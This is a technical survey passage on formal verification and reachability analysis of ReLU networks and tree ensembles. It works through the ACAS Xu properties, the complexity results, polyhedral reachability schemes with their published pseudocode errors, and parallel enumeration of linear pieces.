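# Reachability analysis and formal verification of neural networks and tree ensembles in cyber-physical systems

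## Background: learned components, safety properties and reachable sets

Reachability analysis of a machine-learning model computes every output the model can give for a region of inputs. It is a technique of formal verification, the part of computer science that proves properties of programs mathematically. Engineers apply it to models inside cyber-physical systems, which combine a physical process (control engineers call it the plant) with the software that senses and controls it. Examples include an aircraft and its autopilot, or a power grid and the programs that balance it. When part of that software is a function that a learning algorithm has fitted to data, nobody can tell from its thousands of fitted numbers what it will do in a situation absent from the data. Reachability analysis can sometimes determine this for all the situations in a region at once.

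### Networks and trees as functions

A feed-forward neural network passes a list of numbers through a fixed sequence of layers. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write a network with $n$ layers as

$$f = f_n \circ \dots \circ f_1, \qquad z_i = f_i(z_{i-1}) = \sigma_i(W_i z_{i-1} + b_i),$$

where $z_0$ is the input, $z_n$ is the output, $W_i$ is a matrix of weights and $b_i$ a vector of biases. Training sets the weights and biases. Each entry of $z_i$ is the value of one neuron, and $\sigma_i$ is the activation function, without which the whole stack of layers would collapse into a single linear map. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(t) = \max(0, t)$, applied to each entry separately. A ReLU neuron is active where its input is positive and inactive elsewhere. Once it is clear which neurons are active, the network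 is just a linear function plus a constant, so a ReLU network as a whole is piecewise linear: flat facets joined along creases.

A small network from Tran, Musau and colleagues (2019), in *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, has two inputs, three hidden neurons and two outputs:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 + 0.5), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 1), \quad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 0.5),$$

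$$y_1 = \text{ReLU}(-h_1 + h_3 - 0.5), \quad y_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2 + 0.5).$$

The input $(1, 1)$ gives hidden values $(2.5, 0, 1.5)$ and the output $(0, 3)$.

Decision trees work quite differently. A decision tree applies a chain of tests to the input, each test choosing the left or right branch, until it arrives at a leaf that holds the output. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, define the tree by its leaves,

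$$t(x) = y_i \quad \text{if } x \in X_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, k,$$

where the sets $X_1, \dots, X_k$ do not overlap and together fill the input space. In the trees that standard software produces, every test compares a single input with a constant, so each $X_i$ is a box with sides parallel to the axes. The simplest tree of this sort outputs 1 if $x \le 0$ and 2 otherwise. A perfectly balanced tree of depth $d$ has $2^d$ leaves. Where a ReLU network has facets, a tree has level steps, and its output jumps at their edges.

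A single tree tends to fit its training data too closely, so practitioners combine many. A random forest trains $B$ trees on random subsets of the data and averages them:

$$f_{\text{rf}}(x) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} t_b(x).$$

A gradient boosting machine trains its trees one after another, each to correct the errors that the earlier ones left, and adds them up:

$$f_{\text{gb}}(x) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} t_b(x).$$

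Boosted trees are usually shallow, with depths between about 2 and 10, and the model's complexity comes from the number of trees. Random forests and boosting machines are trained very differently, but the trained models that verification works on have almost the same form. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani therefore treat both as a tree ensemble, $f(x) = p\big(\sum_b t_b(x)\big)$, where the post-processing function $p$ divides by the number of trees $B$ for a forest and does nothing for a plain boosting machine. To output class probabilities, $p$ may be the softmax function, whose $i$-th entry is $e^{y_i} / \sum_j e^{y_j}$. A classifier returns the class with the highest value.

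### Properties and reachable sets

An input-output property consists of an input region $X$ and a set $Y$ of permitted outputs, and it holds if $f(x) \in Y$ for every $x \in X$. Local robustness, for example, requires a classifier to assign class $i^*$ to every input near a given point $x_0$. In this case, $X$ contains all inputs whose coordinates each differ from those of $x_0$ by at most $\epsilon$, and $Y$ contains all outputs in which $y_{i^*}$ is larger than every other entry.

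The reachable set is the image of the region,

$$\mathcal{R} = \{ f(x) : x \in X \}.$$

Let the unsafe region $U$ be everything outside $Y$. The property holds exactly when $\mathcal{R} \cap U = \emptyset$. This restatement turns a claim about infinitely many inputs into a claim about two geometric objects, and a computer can check whether two polyhedra intersect.

Testing cannot do the same job, however many tests there are. Take a network with one input and three hidden neurons:

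$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\delta}\big[\text{ReLU}(x - a) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - a - \delta) + \text{ReLU}(x - a - 2\delta)\big].$$

Its output is 0 everywhere except between $a$ and $a + 2\delta$, where it rises to 1 and falls back to 0. If an output of 1 is unsafe, a million evenly spaced tests will all come back safe whenever the spike fits between two neighbouring test points, and $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small. Tests become sparser as inputs are added. In five dimensions, a million points make a grid with only sixteen values per input. If a million random samples produce no failure, the failure rate is below about three in a million with 95% confidence, for inputs drawn the same way as the samples. This bound can be useful, but it does not rule out a failure at any particular untested point.

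A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, can return "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "holds" for a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it always correctly returns "holds" or "violated". Liu and colleagues restrict their survey to sound methods, some of which give up completeness for speed by computing an over-approximation, a set that contains $\mathcal{R}$ and possibly points that no input produces. If the over-approximation does not intersect $U$, neither does $\mathcal{R}$, which proves the property. If they do intersect, the intersection may contain only points that no input produces.

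The small network above shows how this happens. Let both inputs range over $[0, 2]$ and let the unsafe region be $y_1 \ge 1$. The simplest analysis keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. It finds that $h_1$ lies in $[0.5, 4.5]$ and $h_3$ in $[0, 3.5]$, so $y_1$ is at most $3.5 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 2.5$. Because this bound does not rule out the unsafe region, a sound verifier that has only these bounds must return "unknown". But the property holds, since the true maximum of $y_1$ is 0.5, which the network attains at the input $(0, 2)$. The bound is loose because it pairs the smallest $h_1$, which requires $x_1 = 0$, with the largest $h_3$, which requires $x_1 = 2$, and no input satisfies both. The same bounds would be enough to prove safety if the unsafe region were $y_1 \ge 3$.

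Demonstrating a violation is much simpler than proving that none exists. One input in $X$ whose output lies in $U$ refutes the property, and anyone can confirm it by running the model once.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Researchers in this field have long compared their methods on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance advisor called ACAS Xu. Large commercial aircraft worldwide must carry an older system, TCAS, which warns pilots of nearby traffic. ACAS X is a newer design that computes its alerts by optimising under uncertainty, and its variant for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises turns. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Concerned that certified avionics hardware would not have enough memory for the table, they trained neural networks to imitate it in under three megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used these networks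 as the case study for its verifier. Earlier certification methods had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the paper calls such testing insufficient to rule out faults in a continuous function.

There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five values) and the time $\tau$ until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network has five inputs: the distance $\rho$ from one's own aircraft (the ownship) to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle $\theta$ to the intruder relative to the ownship's heading, the intruder's heading $\psi$ relative to the ownship's, and the two speeds $v_{\text{own}}$ and $v_{\text{int}}$. Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and five outputs, one score for each possible advisory: clear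 of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, not the highest.

Katz and colleagues posed ten properties, and later work refers to them by number.

| Property | Networks | Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all 45 | intruder distant and much slower | score of clear of conflict at most 1500 |
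| 2 | 36 | as in property 1 | clear of conflict does not have the highest score |
| 3 | 42 | intruder straight ahead, flying towards the ownship | clear of conflict does not have the lowest score |
| 4 | 42 | intruder straight ahead, flying away but slower | clear of conflict does not have the lowest score |
| 5 | 1 | intruder near, approaching from the left | advice is strong right |
| 6 | 1 | intruder sufficiently far away | advice is clear of conflict |
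| 7 | 1 | large vertical separation | advice is never a strong turn |
| 8 | 1 | large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | advice is weak left or clear of conflict |
| 9 | 1 | intruder near, previous advice weak right | advice is strong left |
| 10 | 1 | intruder far away | advice is clear of conflict |

Properties 3 and 4 recur most in what follows. Both place the intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead. Property 3 adds $\psi \ge 3.10$, which is nearly head-on, with $v_{\text{own}} \ge 980$ and $v_{\text{int}} \ge 960$. Property 4 adds $\psi = 0$, so that both aircraft fly the same way, with $v_{\text{own}} \ge 1000$ and $700 \le v_{\text{int}} \le 800$: the ownship is catching up. In either case the network must not advise clear of conflict. If $y_1$ is the score of that advisory, the unsafe region is

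$$U = \{ y : y_1 \le y_j \text{ for } j = 2, \dots, 5 \},$$

four linear inequalities. Both properties cover every network except the three for a previous advisory of clear of conflict and $\tau$ of 60, 80 or 100 seconds, so each amounts to 42 separate verification problems.

These are modest requirements. At the speeds in property 3, the aircraft close at more than 1,900 feet per second and would meet in under a second, yet a network that advised a weak turn straight into the intruder's path would still satisfy the property. The limitation comes from analysing the network in open loop, over a single step from input to output. In service the network runs in closed loop, so its advice changes the aircraft's course, which changes the next input. If $s_k$ is the state of the two aircraft at step $k$ and $g$ describes how they move, then in simplified form $s_{k+1} = g(s_k, f(s_k))$, and safety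 means that no state in the sequence is a collision. Katz and colleagues left proving this to future work, suggesting that others combine their method with an existing analysis of the lookup-table controller.

### How hard the problem is

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has a short, quickly checkable certificate, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it: a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for all. In this case the certificate is an input that violates the property. The proof translates a standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT instance is a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU neuron is enough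 for a clause:

$$1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$$

equals 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0. Negation is $1 - x$. Summing over $m$ clauses gives an output that reaches $m$ exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause.

Network inputs are real numbers, so the proof needs a constraint that keeps them close to 0 or 1. The original proof required $\text{ReLU}(\epsilon - x) + \text{ReLU}(x - 1 + \epsilon)$ to lie in $[0, \epsilon]$. For small $\epsilon$, the input $x = 0.5$ satisfies this constraint because both terms are zero. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed to flaws in this part of the argument and to a missing bound on how many digits a violating input might need. They repaired both, so the theorem stands, and they strengthened it by showing that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer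 and one output.

Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a violating input exists. Proving that a property holds for all inputs is the complementary problem and is coNP-hard, as *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) notes. Checking a counterexample takes one evaluation, but a proof that none exists may be enormous.

Hardness has fewer practical consequences than the word suggests. No algorithm can decide every instance in time polynomial in the size of the network unless P = NP, and Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, still put 96% on P and NP being different. Even if they are different, the worst case need not take exponential time. The usual basis for believing that it does was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, roughly that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables, which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted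 in autumn 2026. As Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, the refutation does not give a practical shortcut for every hard problem.

Hardness does not depend on exact weight values either. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, added small random noise to every weight and bias and showed that no sound and complete verifier can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP quickly. The starting networks used to prove this are adversarial constructions, and Soltanalian explicitly makes no claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

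The number of inputs strongly affects how many linear pieces a network can have. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for a network with $d$ inputs, $\ell$ layers and at most $n$ neurons per hidden layer, this number grows no faster than $n^{(\ell-1)d}$. For fixed $d$ and $\ell$, the bound is polynomial in $n$, so a verifier could in principle list and check every piece. For an ACAS Xu network, with $n = 50$, six hidden layers and $d = 5$, the bound is $50^{30}$, or about $10^{51}$. Froese and colleagues argued that such enumeration is essentially the best possible, but their argument assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis and no longer has a sound basis. Tree ensembles present a similar problem because the number of ways to combine paths through different trees can also grow very quickly.

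For ReLU networks, the difficulty comes from not knowing which neurons are active. Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons is bounded, because fixing which neurons are active leaves only a linear program, which computers solve routinely. Within a given input region, many neurons are always active or always inactive, so only the unstable neurons, whose input can take either sign in the region, require separate cases. If there are $k$ unstable neurons, there are at most $2^k$ cases. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

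## Exact reachable sets of ReLU networks and their parallel computation

Because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, a program can compute its reachable set by dividing the input region into cases, mapping each case separately and combining the results. Tran and colleagues published three such schemes in 2019 and implemented them in NNV, a MATLAB toolbox. The exact scheme computes the reachable set, while the lazy scheme computes a crude over-approximation, often in a fraction of a second. The mixing scheme starts with the exact scheme and switches to the lazy one.

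All three work on convex polyhedra, which are sets defined by a finite list of linear inequalities $Ax \le b$. The input region of an ACAS Xu property is a simple example, with a lower and an upper limit on each of the five inputs. An affine map (a linear map plus a constant) turns one convex polyhedron into another, but ReLU folds the polyhedron wherever a neuron's input changes sign, and the result is usually a union of several convex polyhedra.

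### Splitting one neuron at a time

An earlier method, from Xiang, Tran and Johnson's *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017), treated a whole layer at once. It listed all $2^n$ combinations of signs that the inputs to the layer's $n$ neurons might have. For the 50 neurons of an ACAS Xu layer, that is about $10^{15}$ combinations, but the network's inputs produce almost none of them.

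The exact scheme of 2019 takes the neurons in turn, so it never visits most of these combinations. When a polyhedron $I$ arrives at a layer, the scheme applies the weights and biases to get $P = \{Wx + b : x \in I\}$. It finds the smallest and largest value of each coordinate over $P$ by linear programming. It then applies ReLU to one coordinate after another, an operation that Tran and colleagues call stepReLU. If $\pi_i$ is the map that sets the $i$-th coordinate to zero, the operation on neuron $i$ is

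$$\text{ReLU}_i(P) = \begin{cases} P & \text{if } x_i \ge 0 \text{ throughout } P, \\ \pi_i(P) & \text{if } x_i \le 0 \text{ throughout } P, \\ (P \cap \{x_i \ge 0\}) \,\cup\, \pi_i(P \cap \{x_i < 0\}) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The scheme skips a neuron that is always active, since it changes nothing. An always inactive neuron flattens the polyhedron without dividing it. Only an unstable neuron can turn one polyhedron into two, and if the flattened half lies entirely inside the other, the scheme deletes the flattened half. The next neuron's stepReLU operation acts on every polyhedron that remains. The order of the neurons affects the intermediate polyhedra but not the final set. The polyhedra that remain after a layer's last neuron are the input to the next layer, and the output of the last layer is the network's reachable set.

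The published pseudocode (Algorithm 1) has a sign error in its condition for the split, which it gives as $x_{\min} < 0$ and $x_{\max} \le 0$. If a neuron's range includes both negative and positive values, it satisfies none of the three conditions, and the procedure returns the empty set. A verifier built that way could declare a false property proved because it would have no outputs to check. The second inequality should be $x_{\max} > 0$, as it is in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, the next version of the algorithm from the same group (Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues).

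Every cut splits a polyhedron in two and adds an inequality to the description of each half, so the polyhedra in later layers are more numerous and more complicated. Tran and colleagues found that the last two layers usually took more than half of the total time.

### The small network, worked through

The network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and two outputs is small enough to follow by hand. Both inputs range over $[0, 2]$. Before the ReLU function, the hidden neurons receive

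$$z_1 = 2x_1 + 0.5 \in [0.5, 4.5], \quad z_2 = x_1 - x_2 - 1 \in [-3, 1], \quad z_3 = x_1 + x_2 - 0.5 \in [-0.5, 3.5].$$

The first neuron is always active and the other two are unstable, which would allow four sign patterns. But $z_2 > 0$ requires $x_1 > 1$, and then $z_3$ is positive too, so only three patterns occur.

| Active hidden neurons | Inputs | Image in $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ |
|---|---|---|
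| $h_1, h_3$ | $x_1 - x_2 \le 1$ and $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0.5$ | a hexagon in the plane $h_2 = 0$ |
| $h_1$ | $x_1 + x_2 < 0.5$ | a line segment: $h_1$ from 0.5 to 1.5, $h_2 = h_3 = 0$ |
| $h_1, h_2, h_3$ | $x_1 - x_2 > 1$ | a triangle with corners $(2.5, 0, 0.5)$, $(4.5, 1, 1.5)$ and $(4.5, 0, 2.5)$ |

The line segment is part of the hexagon's lower edge, where $x_1 + x_2 = 0.5$, so the scheme deletes it. Two polyhedra go on to the output layer.

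On the hexagon, the inputs to the output neurons are $x_2 - x_1 - 1.5$ and $2x_1 + 1$. The second expression is always positive. The first is positive only in a corner of the input square, where $x_2 > x_1 + 1.5$, and that corner maps to a triangle with vertices $(0, 1)$, $(0.5, 1)$ and $(0, 2)$. Everywhere else in the hexagon $y_1$ is 0 and $y_2$ can be anything from 1 to 5, which adds a vertical line segment. The hidden-layer triangle contributes only outputs with $y_1 = 0$ and $y_2$ between 3 and 5, all of which the segment already contains. (The printed algorithm compares only the two halves of a single split, so it would keep this duplicate. That costs time, not accuracy.)

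The exact output ranges are therefore $[0, 0.5]$ and $[1, 5]$. Tran and colleagues report $[1, 2]$ for the second output, which is the range over the output triangle alone. Their own sample calculation contradicts this, since the input $(1, 1)$ gives the output $(0, 3)$.

The shape of the set gives more information than the two ranges. In the triangle $y_1 \le (2 - y_2)/2$, so $y_1$ is positive only when $y_2$ is below 2. If the unsafe region were "$y_1 \ge 0.25$ and $y_2 \ge 3$", the exact set would be enough to prove the network safe, but the ranges would not, even if they were computed exactly.

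### Boxes instead of polyhedra

The lazy scheme never splits. At each layer it applies the affine map, encloses the result in the smallest axis-aligned box, and replaces any negative bound with zero. The pseudocode (Algorithm 3) again has its signs reversed. It sets bounds to zero when they are at least zero instead of when they are below zero, so a neuron that ranges over $[0.5, 4.5]$ would come out as exactly 0.

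On the small network, this gives $[0, 2.5]$ and $[0, 5]$, again because a box does not capture that $h_1$ and $h_3$ depend on the same inputs. Each later layer starts from the previous layer's enlarged box, so the error accumulates. Tran and colleagues recommend the scheme only for networks with few layers, though the layers may be wide.

Cutting the input region into small cells and treating each separately reduces the error. For a square cell of side $w$ with lower left corner $(a, b)$, the lazy bound on the first output is

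$$-(2a + 0.5) + (a + b + 2w - 0.5) - 0.5 = b - a + 2w - 1.5,$$

provided this is positive. The largest value comes from the cell in the upper left corner of the square, where $a = 0$ and $b = 2 - w$, and it equals $0.5 + w$. With no partition $w = 2$, which gives back 2.5. Tran and colleagues used 16 cells and reported that the ranges then matched the exact ones. For the second output this is right, since the 16 cells give $[1, 5]$. But their cells have side 0.5, so the upper bound on the first output is 1, twice the true maximum. Even 256 cells leave it at 0.625. Halving the error takes four times as many cells with two inputs and 32 times as many with five.

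The mixing scheme tries to spend the exact computation where it matters most. The user sets a maximum number of polyhedra, $N_{\max}$. The scheme proceeds exactly, layer by layer, until the number of polyhedra exceeds this limit. It then draws the smallest box around each polyhedron and measures how far apart two boxes are by comparing their lower corners $l$ and upper corners $u$:

$$d_{ij} = \sqrt{\lVert l_i - l_j \rVert^2 + \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2}.$$

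The paper calls this quantity "overlapness", but it is a distance, so small values mean similar boxes. K-means clustering sorts the boxes into $N_{\max}$ groups. The algorithm then replaces each group with one larger box and processes the remaining layers lazily. In one illustration, Tran and colleagues merged 1,250 polyhedra into 16 boxes and, separately, into 128. Both results followed the original set fairly closely.

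They advise choosing $N_{\max}$ so that only the last layer or two runs lazily. Running only the last layer lazily saved about 30% of the time, and they report that the output ranges were still precise. The ranges stay precise if the lazy step is applied to the polyhedra themselves, because an exact polyhedron has exact bounds after one more affine map, but they may not if the polyhedra are merged first. On the small network, applying the lazy step separately to the two hidden-layer polyhedra gives the correct maximum of 0.5 for $y_1$. With $N_{\max} = 1$, the scheme first merges them into one box, and the bound goes back to 2.5.

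Tran and colleagues also ran the mixing scheme on this network with the 256 cells as inputs and $N_{\max} = 100$. Without merging, they counted 276 polyhedra after the hidden layer and 281 after the output layer. We can use these counts to check which condition their program actually used. The line $x_1 - x_2 = 1$ cuts eight cells in two, which gives 264 polyhedra. The line $x_1 + x_2 = 0.5$ cuts four cells, but the flattened halves are redundant. Another twelve cells only touch one of the lines at a corner, so the largest value of some neuron's input is exactly 0. If the program also splits in this case, each of these cells adds a superfluous single-point polyhedron, and the total is 276. Five more such points in the output layer make 281. The program evidently tested for $x_{\max} \ge 0$, which is wasteful but sound, so the error is only in the condition printed in the paper.

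A test on images of handwritten digits compares the schemes on larger networks. The networks had 784 inputs, one per pixel, and a single output trained to equal the digit. In an image of a one, seven pixels could each change by up to 0.7 on a normalised scale. Rounding the output to the nearest whole number gives the predicted digit, so an output range inside $[0.5, 1.5]$ proves that the network still classifies the image as a one. The times below are for a single core, and the network that timed out had a limit of ten minutes.

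| Network | Exact | Mixing | Lazy, partitioned input | Lazy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers, 141 neurons | $[0.910, 0.956]$, 244 s | $[0, 2.308]$, 163 s | $[0, 6.527]$, 0.27 s | $[0, 10.22]$, 0.005 s |
| 5 layers, 250 neurons | $[0.990, 0.993]$, 685 s | $[0.620, 1.433]$, 73 s | $[0.345, 2.079]$, 0.34 s | $[0, 5.37]$, 0.006 s |
| 2 layers, 1,000 neurons | timed out | timed out | $[0.906, 1.141]$, 9.6 s | $[0.779, 1.258]$, 0.05 s |

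Network depth mattered more than size. On the widest network, the lazy scheme produced a proof in 0.05 seconds, while the exact scheme did not finish. On the six-layer network, the lazy scheme's bounds were useless. The mixing scheme helped only on the network with 250 neurons, where it proved robustness in about a ninth of the exact scheme's time. On the six-layer network, it took two thirds of the exact scheme's time and produced no proof.

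### ACAS Xu in 2019

Tran and colleagues then used an ordinary four-core desktop computer to compute exact reachable sets for six of the 84 problems from properties 3 and 4. In the table, $N_{2,9}$ is the network for the second of five previous advisories and the ninth of nine values of $\tau$.

| Property | Network | Output polyhedra | stepReLU operations saved | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
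| 3 | $N_{2,4}$ | 345 | 6,599 | 4,638 |
| 3 | $N_{2,9}$ | 188 | 3,193 | 2,138 |
| 3 | $N_{5,9}$ | 107 | 2,489 | 1,037 |
| 4 | $N_{2,9}$ | 16 | 436 | 249 |
| 4 | $N_{3,8}$ | 295 | 3,975 | 3,283 |
| 4 | $N_{5,7}$ | 34 | 1,838 | 523 |

All six networks satisfied their property. The computation produced only a few hundred polyhedra, compared with a worst case of $2^{300}$ for 300 hidden neurons, because most neurons are stable over the narrow input regions. The running time was roughly proportional to the number of output polyhedra, at 10 to 16 seconds each.

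Almost all of this time went into building the reachable set. Checking it against the unsafe region took less than three seconds in every case, so verifying a second property over the same input region adds very little time. An engineer can also plot the set to see how close the network's outputs come to the unsafe region.

Sherlock, a tool that bounds each output separately, verified property 4 on $N_{2,9}$. It found that the score for clear of conflict was at least 14.9 and the score for strong left at most 1.27, so clear of conflict could not have the lowest score. To show what separate ranges miss, Tran and colleagues asked whether strong right can score between 15.03 and 15.04 while strong left scores between 1.22 and 1.24. (They print the limits for strong left in reverse order.) Both intervals lie inside Sherlock's ranges, so it would return "unknown". The exact reachable set does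 not contain this combination, which proves that it never occurs. The question is artificial, but the same difficulty arises with any property that relates two outputs whose ranges overlap, such as the property that one advisory scores lower than another.

The polyhedral scheme was slow at proving properties, even for its time. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues later ran it on 90 cores of an Amazon cloud machine, where it finished ten of 17 ACAS Xu problems within an hour. Reluplex was faster on all ten without parallel computing. For property 3 on $N_{2,9}$, the polyhedral scheme took 233 seconds and Reluplex took 61 seconds.

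*NNV* (2020), which describes a later version of the toolbox, attributes the problem to how polyhedra are represented. A program can store a polyhedron as a list of inequalities or as a list of vertices. With inequalities, a cut only adds one more to the list, but applying an affine map can require eliminating variables, which takes a lot of computation. With vertices, the program applies an affine map by mapping each vertex, but a cut requires knowing which vertices are neighbours. The scheme needs both operations at every layer, so it repeatedly converts between the two lists, and one can be much longer than the other. A box in five dimensions has 10 inequalities and 32 vertices, while a box in 50 dimensions has 100 inequalities and about $10^{15}$ vertices. Star sets, which the same group adopted next, avoid the conversion.

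### What more processors buy

Within a layer, each polyhedron can be processed independently, so the program can distribute the polyhedra across cores and combine the results at the end, with no communication in between. Tran and colleagues state that the computation time therefore falls linearly with the number of cores. Their measurements for the digit networks do not follow this linear trend exactly.

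| Exact scheme | 1 core | 2 cores | 4 cores | Speed-up on 4 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers, 141 neurons | 243.6 s | 153.3 s | 142.1 s | 1.7 |
| 5 layers, 250 neurons | 684.6 s | 328.5 s | 222.8 s | 3.1 |

The network with 250 neurons sped up well with more cores. On the smaller one, going from two cores to four cut the running time by only 7%. Under Amdahl's law, if a fraction $s$ of the work cannot be shared, $n$ cores reduce the time to $s + (1 - s)/n$ of the original. For the smaller network, the two-core time implies $s \approx 0.26$ and the four-core time $s \approx 0.44$. These values would be equal if the unshareable part were fixed, so some of the running time must have grown as cores were added. Tran and colleagues also plotted the time for property 3 on $N_{2,9}$ against the number of cores, on a machine that could run 32 threads. The plotted times fall from roughly 2,200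 to 800 seconds, a speedup of less than threefold.

Several things limit the speedup from parallel computation. The computation starts with a single polyhedron, so only one core works in the first layer. In later layers, some polyhedra need much more work than others, because one may cross no folds while its neighbour crosses dozens. The program must finish every polyhedron in a layer before it can start the next layer. If four polyhedra take 1, 1, 1 and 10 seconds, four cores need 10 seconds, whereas they would need 3.25 if the work were divided evenly.

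Starting the parallel workers also takes time. When Tran and colleagues ran the lazy scheme on the partitioned input of the 141-neuron network, it took 0.27 seconds on one core and 0.78 seconds on four, because MATLAB took longer to start its pool of workers than to do the calculation.

Nearly linear speed-up is still possible. The star-set version of the exact scheme, which keeps the layer-by-layer structure, took 790 seconds on one core and 80 on ten for property 3 on network $N_{2,8}$. The reachable set has 421 pieces, enough to keep ten cores busy in the later layers. The claim of linear speed-up is best read as a possibility when there are many more pieces than cores, not as a property of the algorithm.

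### Cutting polyhedra by their vertices

Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*, still split neuron by neuron but stored each bounded polyhedron as a face lattice. The lattice records the polyhedron's faces of every dimension, from vertices and edges up to the facets that form its outer walls, and which faces belong to which. With the lattice in memory, cutting the polyhedron takes little more than looking up signs.

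The square $[0, 2] \times [0, 2]$ and the neuron $z_2 = x_1 - x_2 - 1$ illustrate the method. At the corners $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$, $(2,2)$ and $(0,2)$, the neuron's input is $-1$, $1$, $-1$ and $-3$. The signs differ, so the neuron is unstable. Its exact bounds are the smallest and largest of these values, so no linear program is needed. The input changes sign along the bottom and right edges, and interpolation puts the zero points at $(1, 0)$ and $(2, 1)$. These become new vertices, and a new edge between them splits the square into a triangle and a pentagon. In higher dimensions, the same rule applies to faces of every dimension. Any face with vertices on both sides of the cut splits in two, and the cut creates a new face one dimension lower.

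Storing the face lattice also takes memory. A five-dimensional box has 243 faces, counting the box itself. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (2021) uses a more compact record, a table of zeros and ones that shows which vertices lie on which facets. For the same box, the table has 10 rows and 32 columns, and it still determines the complete face structure.

Processing each piece separately also repeats work, because neighbouring pieces share edges. When a new fold crosses a shared edge, the algorithm computes the same new vertex once for each piece that shares it. In $D$ dimensions an edge inside the region typically belongs to $2^{D-1}$ pieces, which is 16 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu. *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision* (Berzins, 2023) removes this repetition by storing only the vertices and edges of the whole subdivision and cutting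 each edge once. The steps are uniform enough to run on a graphics processor, which handles millions of pieces in seconds. However, the pieces are no longer independent, since they all share one data structure.

### Listing the pieces in 2026

By November 2026, exact enumeration of an ACAS Xu network's linear pieces took seconds. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, listed 39,835 pieces of one such network in 8.0 seconds on a 64-core processor. Two competing tools needed 350 and 1,212 seconds for the same list. The theoretical bound for a network of this shape, about $10^{51}$ pieces, is no guide at all to what happens in practice. (The list consists of pieces of the input region. The output set follows by applying each piece's own affine map.)

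Much of the improvement comes from starting work on the next layer before the current one is finished. The first layer divides the input region into pieces, the second layer divides each of those further, and so on, so the pieces form a tree. A worker takes one parent piece and searches for the pieces inside it. From a known piece, it crosses each boundary by flipping the sign of the neuron responsible, then solves a small linear program to test whether there is a piece of positive size on the other side. As soon as it finds one, it adds that piece to a shared pool, and any idle worker can begin on the next layer there while the first continues its search. Workers don't need a shared list of visited pieces, because they search inside different parents and so never find the same piece.

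Some pieces reach the final layer before others, so a program that checks a property on each piece as it arrives can stop at the first violation. The 2019 layer-by-layer scheme moves all pieces through the network together, so it has no outputs to check until it reaches the last layer.

The network with the most pieces in the comparison had eight inputs and 512 hidden neurons. Yarbrough and colleagues' tool, Hyperlyve, enumerated its 6.4 million pieces in under 16 minutes, while both competitors timed out after an hour. Hyperlyve's advantage disappears on small problems. For a network with 734 pieces, it took 4.6 seconds and one competitor took 3.8.

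Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that counting the linear regions of a ReLU network is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer, and that with two or more hidden layers even approximating the number well is hard. These are worst-case results, but they rule out a fast, general way to predict how long an exact analysis will run or how to divide it evenly among processors.

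The number of inputs limits exact computation much more than the number of neurons does. For random networks with $m$ neurons and $p$ inputs, Yarbrough and colleagues cite an estimate that the expected number of pieces grows like $m^p / p!$. With 300 neurons, going from five inputs to six multiplies this by 50. Berzins considers his own method impractical above eight inputs, even for small networks. He mentions that counting the pieces of a network with 784 inputs and only 22 hidden neurons took tens of hours. The exact scheme could handle the digit networks of 2019 because only seven of their 784 pixels were allowed to change.

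## Star sets and the NNV tool

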